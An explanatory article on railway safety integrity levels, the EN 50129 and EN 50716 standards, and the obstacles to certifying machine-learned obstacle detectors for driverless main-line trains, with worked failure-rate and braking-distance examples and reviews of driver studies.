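# Assessing machine learning in railway signalling and automatic train operation against safety integrity requirements

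## Safety integrity levels, train automation and where machine learning enters

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains apart and stops them from running too fast or onto the wrong track. Its core is the interlocking, which prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes. European railways accept signalling equipment only when the supplier has shown that it will very rarely fail dangerously and that it was developed with corresponding rigour. A single grade, the safety integrity level (SIL), covers both requirements and runs from 1 to 4. Metros have used automatic train operation, in which a computer drives the train, within this scheme for decades. A driverless train on open track also needs equipment to detect people, vehicles and fallen trees ahead, and developers now build that equipment with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples.

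### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

CENELEC, the committee that issues Europe's electrotechnical standards, publishes EN 50129 for safety-related signalling electronics. The draft text of *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident. A green signal in front of an occupied track would be one. Analysts first list the hazards of a planned system, using past experience and structured what-if studies that look for hazards nobody has met yet. For each hazard they work out the consequences and derive a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable hourly rate at which a function may cause the hazard.

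EN 50129 leaves these rates to the railway duty holder, the body accountable for running the railway, and national or international law supplies the criteria for acceptable risk (NEN, 2018). Analysts may estimate the risk to an individual directly, compare the new system with an existing one, or argue qualitatively, but they must produce a list of hazards with a rate for each.

The supplier's engineers then identify the functions whose failure would produce each hazard and divide its THR among them. Each function's share is called its tolerable functional failure rate, which equals the THR if only that function's failure would cause the hazard. Suppose a hazard has a THR of 10⁻⁸ per hour and the failure of either of two functions would cause it. The two functions' rates add up, so each could be given 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The engineers then read each function's safety integrity level from a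 table.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour and function | Average time between failures of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | about 11 years or less |

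Both functions in the example fall in SIL 4. The last column assumes a single unit running continuously, but railways own many units, so dangerous failures are more frequent across a fleet. A thousand units, each at the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows, would together produce a dangerous failure about every eleven years. Basic Integrity covers functions that matter to safety but need no SIL. If a function would need a rate below 10⁻⁹, the engineers must divide it into independent parts or back it up with other technical or operational measures.

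*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, cites a 2001 account by Peter Wigger that puts the Copenhagen metro's interlocking and speed supervision at SIL 4 and its door management at SIL 3. The paper also equates SIL 4 with one failure every 100,000 years, which is true only at the strict end of the SIL 4 band.

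*Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), Abbott Risk Consulting's guidance note for the international railway industry, warns against two common misreadings of SILs. A SIL belongs to a function in a particular application, so it is a mistake to call a piece of equipment "SIL 4" without naming both. The table gives the level required for a tolerable rate, but a level on a certificate does not prove that the equipment achieves that rate.

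### Failures that engineers count and failures they try to prevent

A random failure occurs by chance: a relay sticks, or a chip burns out. Manufacturers and operators have records of how often such parts fail, so engineers can give each part a rate and combine the rates. For two units that must both fail before anything dangerous happens, the NEN text has this approximation:

λ ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × (T₁ + T₂)

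Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the failure rates of the two units, and T₁ and T₂ are the times the system needs to detect a fault in each and force a safe state. If two identical units each fail once in 10,000 hours and the system needs one hour to detect a fault and react, the pair fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 2, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a fault goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours until a maintenance visit, the rate rises to something like 10⁻⁵, only about ten times better than a single unit. Much of the work in designing signalling hardware therefore goes into shortening the time needed to detect a fault and react.

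The formula holds only if the two units fail independently. A shared cause, such as a power surge, can make both fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. A programming mistake does the same when both units run the same program, because both copies will make the same error at the same moment. This kind of duplication therefore protects against broken hardware but not against wrong software.

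Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design or code, not from wear or breakage, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. All software failures are systematic. EN 50129 takes the position that such failures cannot be assessed quantitatively, so it prescribes development methods instead of a numerical target for them. For each SIL, tables in the railway standards mark development techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. SIL 1 requires sound ordinary practice, such as a quality system, documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment, and the higher levels add rigour. A supplier that has followed the methods for its level may leave systematic failures out of the failure rate calculation.

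Abbott Risk Consulting describes a SIL 4 train door interlock whose hardware and software are assessed differently. For the hardware, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures combine into a dangerous failure, and calculate that random failures occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the software, they select techniques from the software standard and collect evidence that competent people applied them. Engineers often enter zero as the probability of a software failure in such calculations to leave software out, and the guidance note warns against reading this as a claim that software does not fail.

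*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) reports that the pairing of SIL 4 techniques with the SIL 4 rate began as the expert opinion of the groups who wrote the standards, and that the industry endorsed it. Short, a retired signalling engineer, tried to test the pairing. He gathered published figures for one type of onboard train control equipment and four makes of interlocking, covering about 710 million equipment hours with no known accident due to a dangerous failure. Assuming one accident had occurred gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But most dangerous failures harm nobody. In Britain, trains passed signals at danger in potentially dangerous ways about 500 times for each resulting accident, and Short assumed a similar ratio, between 100 and 1,000, for signalling failures. That gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

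The result is an upper bound that reflects limited data, so it is not evidence that SIL 4 equipment performs badly, but it does show that 710 million hours are too few to settle the matter. Abbott Risk Consulting estimates that demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 10 billion hours, or roughly a million years, of operation without such a failure. It also finds claims better than SIL 2 hard to support from service records or tests. Railways' confidence in SIL 4 software therefore rests mostly on how it was written.

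Short also questions the division itself. A defect in a program causes a failure when a particular condition triggers it, much as a weak component fails at a certain temperature or voltage. To an operator who knows of neither the defect nor the weakness, both failures look random. He says the two differ in how well engineers can predict them and in the defences engineers use. This point has little practical importance for an interlocking, whose designers can list the inputs, but it matters more for a camera, which hardly ever records exactly the same picture twice.

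### Three standards, a safety case and an assessor

EN 50126 sets out the process for specifying and demonstrating a railway system's reliability, availability, maintainability and safety throughout its life. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic signalling systems, including their hardware and the evidence for accepting them. EN 50716 covers the development of railway software. It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains.

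CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129 in April 2026. The Slovak publication, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), gives 31 May 2029 as the date by which countries must withdraw conflicting national standards. The significant changes listed in its foreword include cybersecurity, development tools and a new column of techniques for Basic Integrity, but not the SIL bands.

The supplier brings its evidence together in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must cover quality management, safety management, the technical design and the numerical targets. To achieve the SIL, the supplier must both meet the numerical targets and follow the prescribed methods. Suppliers often write a generic safety case for a product before they know where a railway will install it. That case includes conditions of use, and somebody must show that they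 hold on each line where the product is installed.

An independent assessor, who has had no part in the development, examines whether the system meets its safety requirements and judges whether it is fit for its purpose. Assessors word their verdicts cautiously. In *Safety Assessment Report for the DK STM Cubicle*, Lyngby reports that the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF found no evidence against using a Danish signalling cubicle as a SIL 4 system, and judged that the submitted documents justified recommending it for future applications. SINTEF was judging the documents and the quality of the work behind them, and could not have measured a SIL 4 failure rate.

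### What changes when the driver leaves the cab

On an automated train, automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and movement authorities, which are permissions to run as far as a given point, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds either. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, coasting and stopping at platforms. Because ATP stops the train if ATO drives too fast, designers can concentrate the strictest development work on ATP. Some ATO functions do protect people directly, such as door control and protection against rolling forward, and Abbott Risk Consulting accepts a SIL only for these ATO functions.

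The industry grades automation from 0 to 4 by how much of the staff's work the equipment takes over.

| Grade of automation | Who drives | Who watches the track ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight, without ATP | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, under the supervision of ATP | Driver |
| GoA 2 | ATO, with a driver in the cab | Driver |
| GoA 3 | ATO, with staff on board but no driver in the cab | Equipment, unless the line is closed |
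| GoA 4 | ATO, and no staff need be on board | Equipment, unless the line is closed |

The large step in automation is from GoA 2 to GoA 3. A driver at GoA 2 may hardly touch the controls, but still watches the track, checks that nobody is caught in the doors before departure, notices smoke or strange noises, and takes charge when something goes wrong. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025), from the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research and its partners, regard watching the danger zone ahead as the hardest of these tasks to replace. Signalling cannot help with it, because track circuits and axle counters locate trains and ATP acts on that information, but none of them detects a child on the rails or a car stuck on a level crossing.

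Engineers also cannot base the required SIL on the human driver being replaced. Human error rates may appear to fall within a SIL band, but they mix random and systematic errors, and Abbott Risk Consulting concludes that nobody can assure a human driver to any SIL. The SIL that obstacle detection needs is therefore disputed.

Lille has run a driverless metro since 1983, and Nuremberg runs driverless underground lines today. Tagiew and colleagues repeat the nickname "horizontal lifts" for such systems, because the trains run in tunnels or other enclosed spaces where the public cannot easily reach the track. The enclosure removes most of the hazard, so the trains need no on-board computer vision; at most, a line has sensors that monitor the track at the platforms. In the terms of the hazard analysis, the rate of the dangerous condition is low before any electronics are added. Main lines have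 level crossings and long unfenced stretches, and enclosing them completely would be too expensive for any operator.

### How a neural network learns to see a person

Engineers have no good way to write rules that describe what a person looks like to a camera, because people crouch, carry umbrellas, wear dark coats and stand half hidden behind signal posts. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) write in the Siemens paper *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* that traditional automation alone cannot deliver GoA 4 on open infrastructure and that developers now use machine learning for the perception tasks.

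The usual tool is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. Its input is a picture, encoded as three numbers per pixel. Its output describes rectangles in the picture, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the rectangles meaningless.

To train the network, people first collect pictures and mark the right answers on them. The collection that Tagiew and colleagues recorded at a test centre in Görlitz has 12,205 pictures with 33,556 marked persons. An algorithm first drew rectangles around the persons and human reviewers corrected them, which saved up to 60 per cent of the manual work. The training program feeds the network a batch of pictures, measures how far its rectangles lie from the marked ones, and changes every weight slightly to reduce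 the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the network on pictures they kept out of training.

A trained neural network is a file of weights. Its developers write the training program and can specify that the network shall detect people up to a certain distance, but they do not write the steps it uses to tell a person from a bush. The network learns these from training examples, which take the place of a detailed specification. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it and check that code by reading it. This is not possible with a file of weights, because no line in it corresponds to a sentence in a specification.

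A machine learning model can learn the wrong feature from its training examples. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" model, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's movements. Tagiew and colleagues guarded against one such error. Data protection would normally have led them to blur faces, but then every picture with a person in it would also have contained a blurred patch, and a network might have learned to detect blur instead of people. Such a network would have scored well on test pictures from the same collection and failed on a real track. They therefore obtained the actors' agreement to leave the faces unblurred.

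Examples also leave gaps. The Görlitz actors varied in age, clothing, posture and mobility, and one lay on the rails. But the train always moved away from them, for their safety, and the team recorded nothing at night. Zeller and colleagues argue more generally that a data set cannot cover every corner case, whereas traditional software "ensures the correctness in every corner case". They are right about data sets but overstate the reliability of traditional software, which also contains errors. The railway standards exist largely for that reason.

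One response is to restrict the function to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions, such as line, speed, weather and light, in which it is meant to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give a simple example of a factory camera that checks welds. Experts set the acceptable brightness and allowed the part to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and shift by at most 5 millimetres. Railway weather can't be controlled, so a railway ODD has more dimensions and the train has to detect when it leaves them. In the process that Zeller and colleagues propose, engineers write the ODD before the hazard analysis, use it to prepare the training data, and monitor the train in service for situations outside it, which should put the system into a safe state. If a network were trained only on the Görlitz pictures, there would be no evidence to support including darkness in its ODD.

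When such a network misses somebody, it produces a false negative, reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. Nothing has broken, and the same picture fed to the same weights would normally give the same wrong answer, so the failure is systematic by definition. Yet developers can measure it somewhat like a random failure, by showing the network thousands of pictures and counting its misses. The tables of prescribed techniques offer little help because they are meant for programs that people specify in detail and then write. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far short of the rates a SIL demands, and give this as a reason why railways do not yet use them in safety-critical functions. The gap is surely wide, but its size is hard to state, because accuracy is a share of pictures and a THR is a number of failures per hour.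 A camera takes many pictures of one pedestrian, and a detector that misses the first may well miss the next ten for the same reason.

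## EN 50716, the railway software standard, on machine learning

A supplier who wants to use a trained neural network in a safety function has to account for it in the standard's tables of development techniques, because a SIL depends on development methods as well as the failure rate. The tables contain a row on artificial intelligence (AI), but it was originally meant for something quite different from neural networks.

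### A row about repairing faults

The railway standards build on IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety. A table in Part 3, which covers software, lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. In the conference paper *Digital Train Control*, Erskine and Milburn (2019), two engineers at the consultancy GHD, take this entry as guidance on AI in general and conclude that the safety standards need to catch up with the technology.

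Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, consulted the IEC's own explanation of the term in part 7. It describes AI as an aid for forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance, with rules that engineers derive from the specification and check against it. That description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s much better than a network trained on pictures. The concern was that control systems might respond to a fault by changing their own behaviour. An interlocking that finds one of its processors faulty should hold its signals at red. If it worked out a new way of setting routes instead, its behaviour would be unpredictable. The neighbouring row, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same mark.

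Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row does not cover a learned function inside a control system, because such a function is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. That leaves the general requirement that a safety system be predictable, which they would meet statistically, by counting a model's errors as random failures. Their reading of the row's history is convincing, but it gives a supplier little help, because a standard written without machine learning in mind has no approved method for it.

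*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) found that EN 50128, the signalling software standard at the time, mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct defects and decide on maintenance, and only at SIL 0 (the older name for software below SIL 1). *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that EN 50128 did not recommend AI at any higher level.

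### Row 13 and what a developer has to justify

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, closed the gap that Braband and Schäbe had found in IEC 61508. It removed the old description of AI as fault correction and left its place in the annex on techniques blank. Row 13 of the software architecture table (Table A.3) is now titled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and refers to a new clause, Annex C.3.

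| Standard and row | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, "artificial intelligence / fault correction" | Level does not exist | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | No recommendation (Basic Integrity) | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

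A developer may use a technique rated "not recommended" but must give the reasons in the Software Quality Assurance Plan, which records how the team will develop the software, or in a document the plan refers to. CENELEC does not prescribe what the reasons should contain. A developer might explain why no conventional program can recognise a person in a camera image, limit the function to a narrow ODD, and describe the additional tests. Some might borrow the structure of ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles.

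Table A.3 of EN 50716 includes approved combinations of techniques. One for SIL 3 and SIL 4 consists of defensive programming (checking that values are plausible before using them), error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one further technique from a short list. If the developer uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and may examine only whether the team applied it correctly. If the developer justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A developer who adds machine learning therefore needs the assessor's agreement on the method itself, and two assessors could reasonably disagree.

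Traceability is another obstacle, and at the higher levels probably a bigger one than row 13. Another table in EN 50716 makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the team must be able to follow each requirement through the design to the code and its tests. Developers cannot omit a mandatory technique by giving a written justification. At SIL 1 and SIL 2 traceability is highly recommended, so a developer may replace it with something else and explain why. Even if CENELEC deleted row 13, a neural network in a SIL 4 function would still fail the traceability requirement.

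The requirements are much easier to meet at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, where CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against machine learning and the developer needs no independent software assessor. The standard also allows engineers to assign different levels to well-separated parts of a system, so they can combine a machine-learned part at Basic Integrity with a conventional part that has a SIL, provided that the hazard analysis supports the division.

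Table A.3 has some legal weight in the European Union. Under European Commission Decision (EU) 2025/424, suppliers who follow EN 50716 are presumed to meet certain requirements of the EU's signalling rules. CENELEC links this presumption to the main clauses and to Annexes A and B, which include the table. Annex C, which includes the pages on machine learning, is only guidance. National standards bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the older software standards, but suppliers may keep reusing software they developed under them.

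### Why requirements get lost in training

Annex C.3 begins with how railway engineers normally build confidence in software. They break a system requirement into software requirements, assign these to components, write the components and check each step against the one before. For example, a requirement that a train shall not exceed 80 km/h on a certain curve becomes a requirement to compare measured speed with a stored limit, then a small component that makes the comparison, then a few lines of code and a test at 79, 80 and 81 km/h. Engineers cannot break down a requirement to detect a person at 300 metres in the same way, because they cannot assign parts of it to particular weights in a machine learning model.

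CENELEC separates the trained weights from the parts of a machine learning system that can be developed conventionally. The untrained model and the training algorithm are ordinary programs, so if the function needs a SIL, the team must develop them by the ordinary rules. The team can also develop the platform software for the train's computer conventionally.

EN 50716's clause on configuration data is hard to apply to learned weights, because its methods rely on an engineer knowing what each entry ought to be. Signalling suppliers often write one generic interlocking program and load it with data about a particular station, such as its points, signals and permitted routes. For such data, the standard offers tabular specifications and functional tests, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 it highly recommends proving the data correct mathematically. A signalling engineer can see from a track plan that a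 route needs a certain set of points to lie to the left. Weights are also numbers that a fixed program reads, but there is no plan that gives their correct values.

### Four problems that CENELEC calls hard

The annex then describes four challenges as hard, meaning that neither existing techniques nor those under development can yet be relied on to solve them.

Training data have to be sufficiently complete and accurate. Developers use machine learning where they cannot write the requirement as a truth table, which lists every combination of inputs with the correct output for each. A tester can try all 1,024 combinations for an interlocking function with ten on/off inputs, but no such list exists for pictures of a railway line. Erskine and Milburn list trespassers, animals, lineside fires, floods, snow, road vehicles and track workers among the things drivers deal with on open lines, and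 they note that the British train driver manual is 948 pages long. A team could collect thousands of pictures of people and cars and still have none of a sheep lying between the rails in snow. CENELEC wants enough cases to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that an unrepresented situation will occur, but it gives no figure for any SIL.

Trained software is difficult to verify because the usual measures of thoroughness are much less useful for it. In a speed supervision program, a tester can count the branches that the tests have exercised, and the count will show that the braking branch is untested if no test has made the train exceed its limit. A typical detection network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty track may exercise nearly all the code, and the coverage figure is close to useless. Static analysis, which examines a program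 without running it, can find mistakes such as a variable that the program reads before setting it, but it cannot find a weight that makes the network overlook people in wheelchairs. Engineers can read every weight but cannot tell from the weights what the network will do, so CENELEC is slightly inaccurate in attributing the difficulty to a structure that is not visible or analysable.

Even a network that passes its tests may have learned the wrong function. Validation checks that a product does what its users need, and the annex points out that machine learning's main advantage, handling cases that nobody specified, also makes validation hard. If a team recorded most of its pictures of people during track work, the network might learn to detect orange vests instead of people, a "Clever Hans" error, and miss a teenager in a dark jacket crossing the line. More pictures of track workers would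 raise its test score without correcting the error, which the team would find only if somebody thought to test for it.

The fourth challenge combines adversarial attacks with missing causality. An adversarial attack is a small change to a picture, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify an object. For example, a vandal might attach a printed pattern to a level crossing barrier so that the detector no longer recognises the car behind it. The annex attributes this to the network's reliance on statistical correlations instead of causal relations. This reliance can also cause errors without an attacker. If most people in the training pictures stand at level crossings, a network may treat the crossing as evidence of a person and give a low score to somebody walking along the track far from any road. The two cases would need different defences. Wider data collection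 can reduce errors of the second kind, but deliberate attacks are also a security matter, and EN 50716 leaves cybersecurity to other standards.

Conventional software also has faults, and CENELEC concedes in the introduction to EN 50716 that there is no known way to prove reasonably complex safety software free of them. But a reviewer can look for them by reading the specification and the code, whereas the developers of a neural network have to guess which picture would expose a fault. This makes verification the most serious of the four problems in practice, because methods for solving it would also help with the other three.

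### The draft amendment of April 2026

In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment, prA1, for comment by 26 June. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the draft's text and the committee's reasons for it. The committee wanted to clear up misunderstandings of the provisions on AI without changing the technical requirements. It considered less restrictive rules premature because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields were still at an early stage. It also wanted developers to feel free to explore AI where doing so is safe.

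The misunderstanding mostly concerned development tools. An engineer who asked a language model to draft test cases for an interlocking could have concluded from row 13 that this was also "not recommended" and needed a rationale. The draft states that Table A.3 covers the architecture of run-time functions, meaning software that runs while the railway is operating. It does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. An obstacle detector on a moving train is a run-time function, so row 13 still applies to it. A supplier probably could not avoid the row by calling the weights application data, because the trained network itself runs on the train.

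For AI-based tools, the draft refers to the existing rules, which divide tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the executable software. Errors in a T2 tool, such as a test program generator, can hide a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable software. The draft notes that tools in all three classes may use AI. Models in cloud services change without any action by the customer, but a railway supplier may have to rebuild the same software many years later. The draft therefore advises recording the versions of models and data sets and considering local copies.

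The new guidance also covers independence. The existing rules separate testers from designers so that they do not share the same misconceptions. If one language model wrote both the code and its tests, the same misconception could appear in both, even if two different people signed the documents.

The four hard challenges remain in the draft, but their introduction no longer includes the claim that industry uses AI components only where there are no requirements for rigorous software verification. The marks in row 13 stay the same, and only the cross-reference to the annex changes.

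The amendment is not in force. iTeh Standards lists it at the enquiry stage, with publication forecast for 25 April 2027, and gives no result for the enquiry that closed in June. CENELEC may still change the wording or reject the amendment. Either outcome would make little difference to a supplier of obstacle detection, because the draft contains no new requirement.

### The ISO/IEC documents

Outside the railway committees, the international bodies ISO and IEC have produced a technical report on the same problem, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It describes properties, risk factors, methods and processes for three uses of AI:

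- AI inside a safety function, as in a camera-based obstacle detector
- conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

EN 50716 covers the learned obstacle detector in row 13, a conventional safety function in its ordinary requirements, and the AI that helps to write such a function in its tool rules. TR 5469 is more useful to a developer than row 13 because it discusses methods, while row 13 only calls for a justification. But TR 5469 is a technical report, which does not impose requirements, so nobody can certify a product as compliant with it. The follow-on ISO/IEC work, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

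Nothing in EN 50716 prevents a railway supplier from using either document. The standard allows techniques from outside its tables if the supplier justifies their effectiveness and suitability in the quality assurance plan, and TR 5469 would be an obvious source for the rationale that row 13 requires. However, the assessor need not accept it, because EN 50716 does not cite the report and methods do not gain the presumption of conformity with the EU's signalling rules merely by coming from ISO/IEC. TS 22440 would have the same status in a railway project unless CENELEC adopted it or referred to it. In its reasons for prA1, CENELEC's committee found that mature and widely accepted standards were lacking, and it made no exception for TR 5469.

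## What integrity level obstacle detection needs

How hard it is for a learned obstacle detector to meet EN 50716 depends on the detector's SIL. Engineers disagree on what that level should be, partly because drivers have always done this task and nobody ever set a tolerable hourly rate for their oversights. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's railway research programme, Europe's Rail, covers three modules of an automated train and leaves the fourth, perception, to a separate work package.

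The other reason is that a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so it would hit many obstacles even if the driver or the detector noticed them immediately. Counting every missed obstacle as a dangerous failure therefore leads to a much stricter requirement than counting only the misses that changed the outcome.

### Braking distance and eyesight

The stopping distance d depends on the speed v, the time t before the brakes take effect and the deceleration a:

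d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A train at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres per second. If its brakes take effect two seconds after the driver first sees an obstacle, it travels 67 metres before it starts to slow. If it then decelerates at 0.8 m/s², a plausible rate for a passenger train in an emergency, it travels another 694 metres before stopping, for a total of about 760 metres. At 160 km/h the total is about 1,320 metres.

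*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects published measurements of how far drivers can see. In one set of German field experiments, drivers detected a person in daylight at a median distance of 240 metres. On the assumptions above, the train would still be travelling at about 104 km/h when it reached that person. Braking would delay its arrival only from 7.2 to about 7.6 seconds after the driver first saw them, so the horn would probably help more than the brakes.

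| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Highest speed from which the train could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, day (German field tests) | 400 m | 85 km/h |
| Passenger car, day (German field tests) | 300 m | 73 km/h |
| Person, day (German field tests) | 240 m | 65 km/h |
| Child-sized target, good visibility (Russian field tests) | 186 m | 57 km/h |
| Person or car at night (German field tests) | under 60 m | under 30 km/h |
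| Fallen rock (Japanese accident statistics) | 30 m | 20 km/h |

The distances are medians, except the one for the child-sized target, which is a mean. The last column uses the same reaction time and deceleration as the example. The measurements do not agree closely. An adult-sized target in the Russian tests had a mean detection distance of 323 metres, well above the German figure for a person. But all the distances fall far short of 760 metres, and a curve or fog would shorten them further.

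Tagiew and Balaji also cite an analysis by Lahneche and colleagues of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. According to the analysis, drivers could avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility, with a confidence interval from 16 to 40 per cent, and only about 12 per cent in all conditions. If the 12 per cent figure is right, a train with nobody watching the track would have roughly 13 per cent more collisions than a train with a driver. This supports a low SIL, since the function prevents few accidents. It is also a reason not to limit the function to what a driver can do, because a sensor that could identify a person at 800 metres would prevent collisions that drivers cannot.

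Accident records do not show how reliably drivers notice obstacles. To study this, the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), where Tagiew and Balaji work, funded the simulator project ATO-SENSE. Forty-three qualified drivers drove simulated routes and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, which appeared about 800 metres ahead. The project published the reaction time and distance for 711 reactions, but not the number of cubes that drivers missed. A certifier can therefore use the data to judge how quickly a detector should respond, but not how often it may miss an obstacle. The drivers were also probably more alert than they would be in service, because they met obstacles far more often.

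### The survey of Serbian drivers

In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how safe the existing system is before setting a requirement for its replacement. Accident statistics leave out most encounters with obstacles because most end without harm, so in 2020 the team surveyed 68 train drivers from three Serbian operators, who had an average of 21.7 years' experience. The team asked the drivers which dangerous events they had experienced, how often, and how they had reacted.

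| Event | Collisions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 6 |
| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 |
| At a level crossing | 69 | 217 |
| Person | 53 | 255 |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 |

The collisions with people include suicides. Most drivers remembered exact numbers only for collisions with railway vehicles, landslides and people, and gave approximate frequencies for the rest, so Rosić and colleagues relied mainly on Danish safety reports for frequencies and used the survey to fill gaps, for example on near misses with animals. The near misses are consistent with drivers avoiding only a low share of collisions, because a person may step off the track in time, with or without a blast of the horn, and the published counts do not separate these cases from those in which braking helped.

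The drivers' accounts of how they judge an obstacle are harder to turn into a specification. Drivers consider its distance, position and movement, and even a person's body language. A driver who sees a track worker on the rails will usually only sound the horn, because track workers are trained to move away in time, but will brake for a small child even at a great distance. A car leaving a level crossing worries a driver less than one racing towards it, even though the second car is not yet on the track. Rosić and colleagues conclude that a detector must classify obstacles and follow their movement, because a train that stopped for every object would hardly run, and emergency braking itself risks derailment.

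Their basic requirement is that a detector be at least as safe as a driver. They ask that the equipment itself have at least the same SIL as other on-board control and signalling devices, and they expect learned detectors to work up to SIL 4. This combination is odd, because SIL 4 hardware and software would be doing a task in which they only have to match a human who sees about 60 metres at night. They also suggest introducing detectors widely at GoA 3 so that the systems can learn from experience. But at GoA 3 nobody in the cab watches the track, so it would be much safer to gather that experience at GoA 2, where a driver can correct the detector.

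### ATO-RISK

The DZSF had already commissioned a study of the SIL question. Experts at a 2019 workshop had found that main-line trains at GoA 3 and GoA 4 lacked agreed criteria for acceptable risk, and the ATO-RISK project was meant to supply them for Germany's federal railways. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe the project in the conference proceedings *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (Oetting and Milius, 2023). Several of them are from Siemens Mobility, which would have to build equipment to the resulting level.

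The team listed the functions an automated train must perform and worked out what could happen if each failed. Where a recognised rule already controlled the hazard, they adopted it. Otherwise they estimated the risk with a German pre-standard, DIN VDE V 0831-103, because Germany lacks the data for a fully numerical analysis. Under this method, analysts first assign the failure to an accident class, described by typical events and checked against Deutsche Bahn's accident database, and they lean towards the more severe class. They then give credit for barriers, meaning anything else that might prevent the accident. A matrix converts the two judgements into a tolerable hourly failure rate, which determines the SIL.

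*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) concludes that obstacle detection needs at most SIL 3, and that a lower level may be acceptable under certain technical and operational conditions. Judging by the method, these conditions could include a lower train speed, which can lead to a milder accident class, and a fence along the line, which reduces the number of people who get onto it.

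Station platforms are the clearest case of a lower integrity level. For a train entering a station slowly, the ATO-RISK team adopted VDV 399, the guideline behind Nuremberg's driverless underground, whose requirements all amount to SIL 1. A detector that follows it must find a ball 30 centimetres across, weighing 10 kilograms where weight is relevant, and may ignore anything smaller. For a train passing the platform without stopping, the team made a separate estimate because it considered metro experience irrelevant at the higher speed.

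The level also depends on whom the detector has to protect. German law forbids unauthorised people to enter the railway, and the team treated this as a recognised rule that sufficiently controls the risk to trespassers and suicides. It carried out full risk estimates for children, people with disabilities and anyone who falls onto the track by accident. Trains should still detect trespassers as well as possible, but no calculated rate applies to them. The exclusion has a legal basis, but the ban does not stop people from entering the track. Rosić and colleagues report that the victims in the vast majority of obstacle accidents are level crossing users and people crossing the track without authorisation. The exclusion also makes little technical difference, because a camera cannot tell a trespassing adult from one who has slipped down an embankment.

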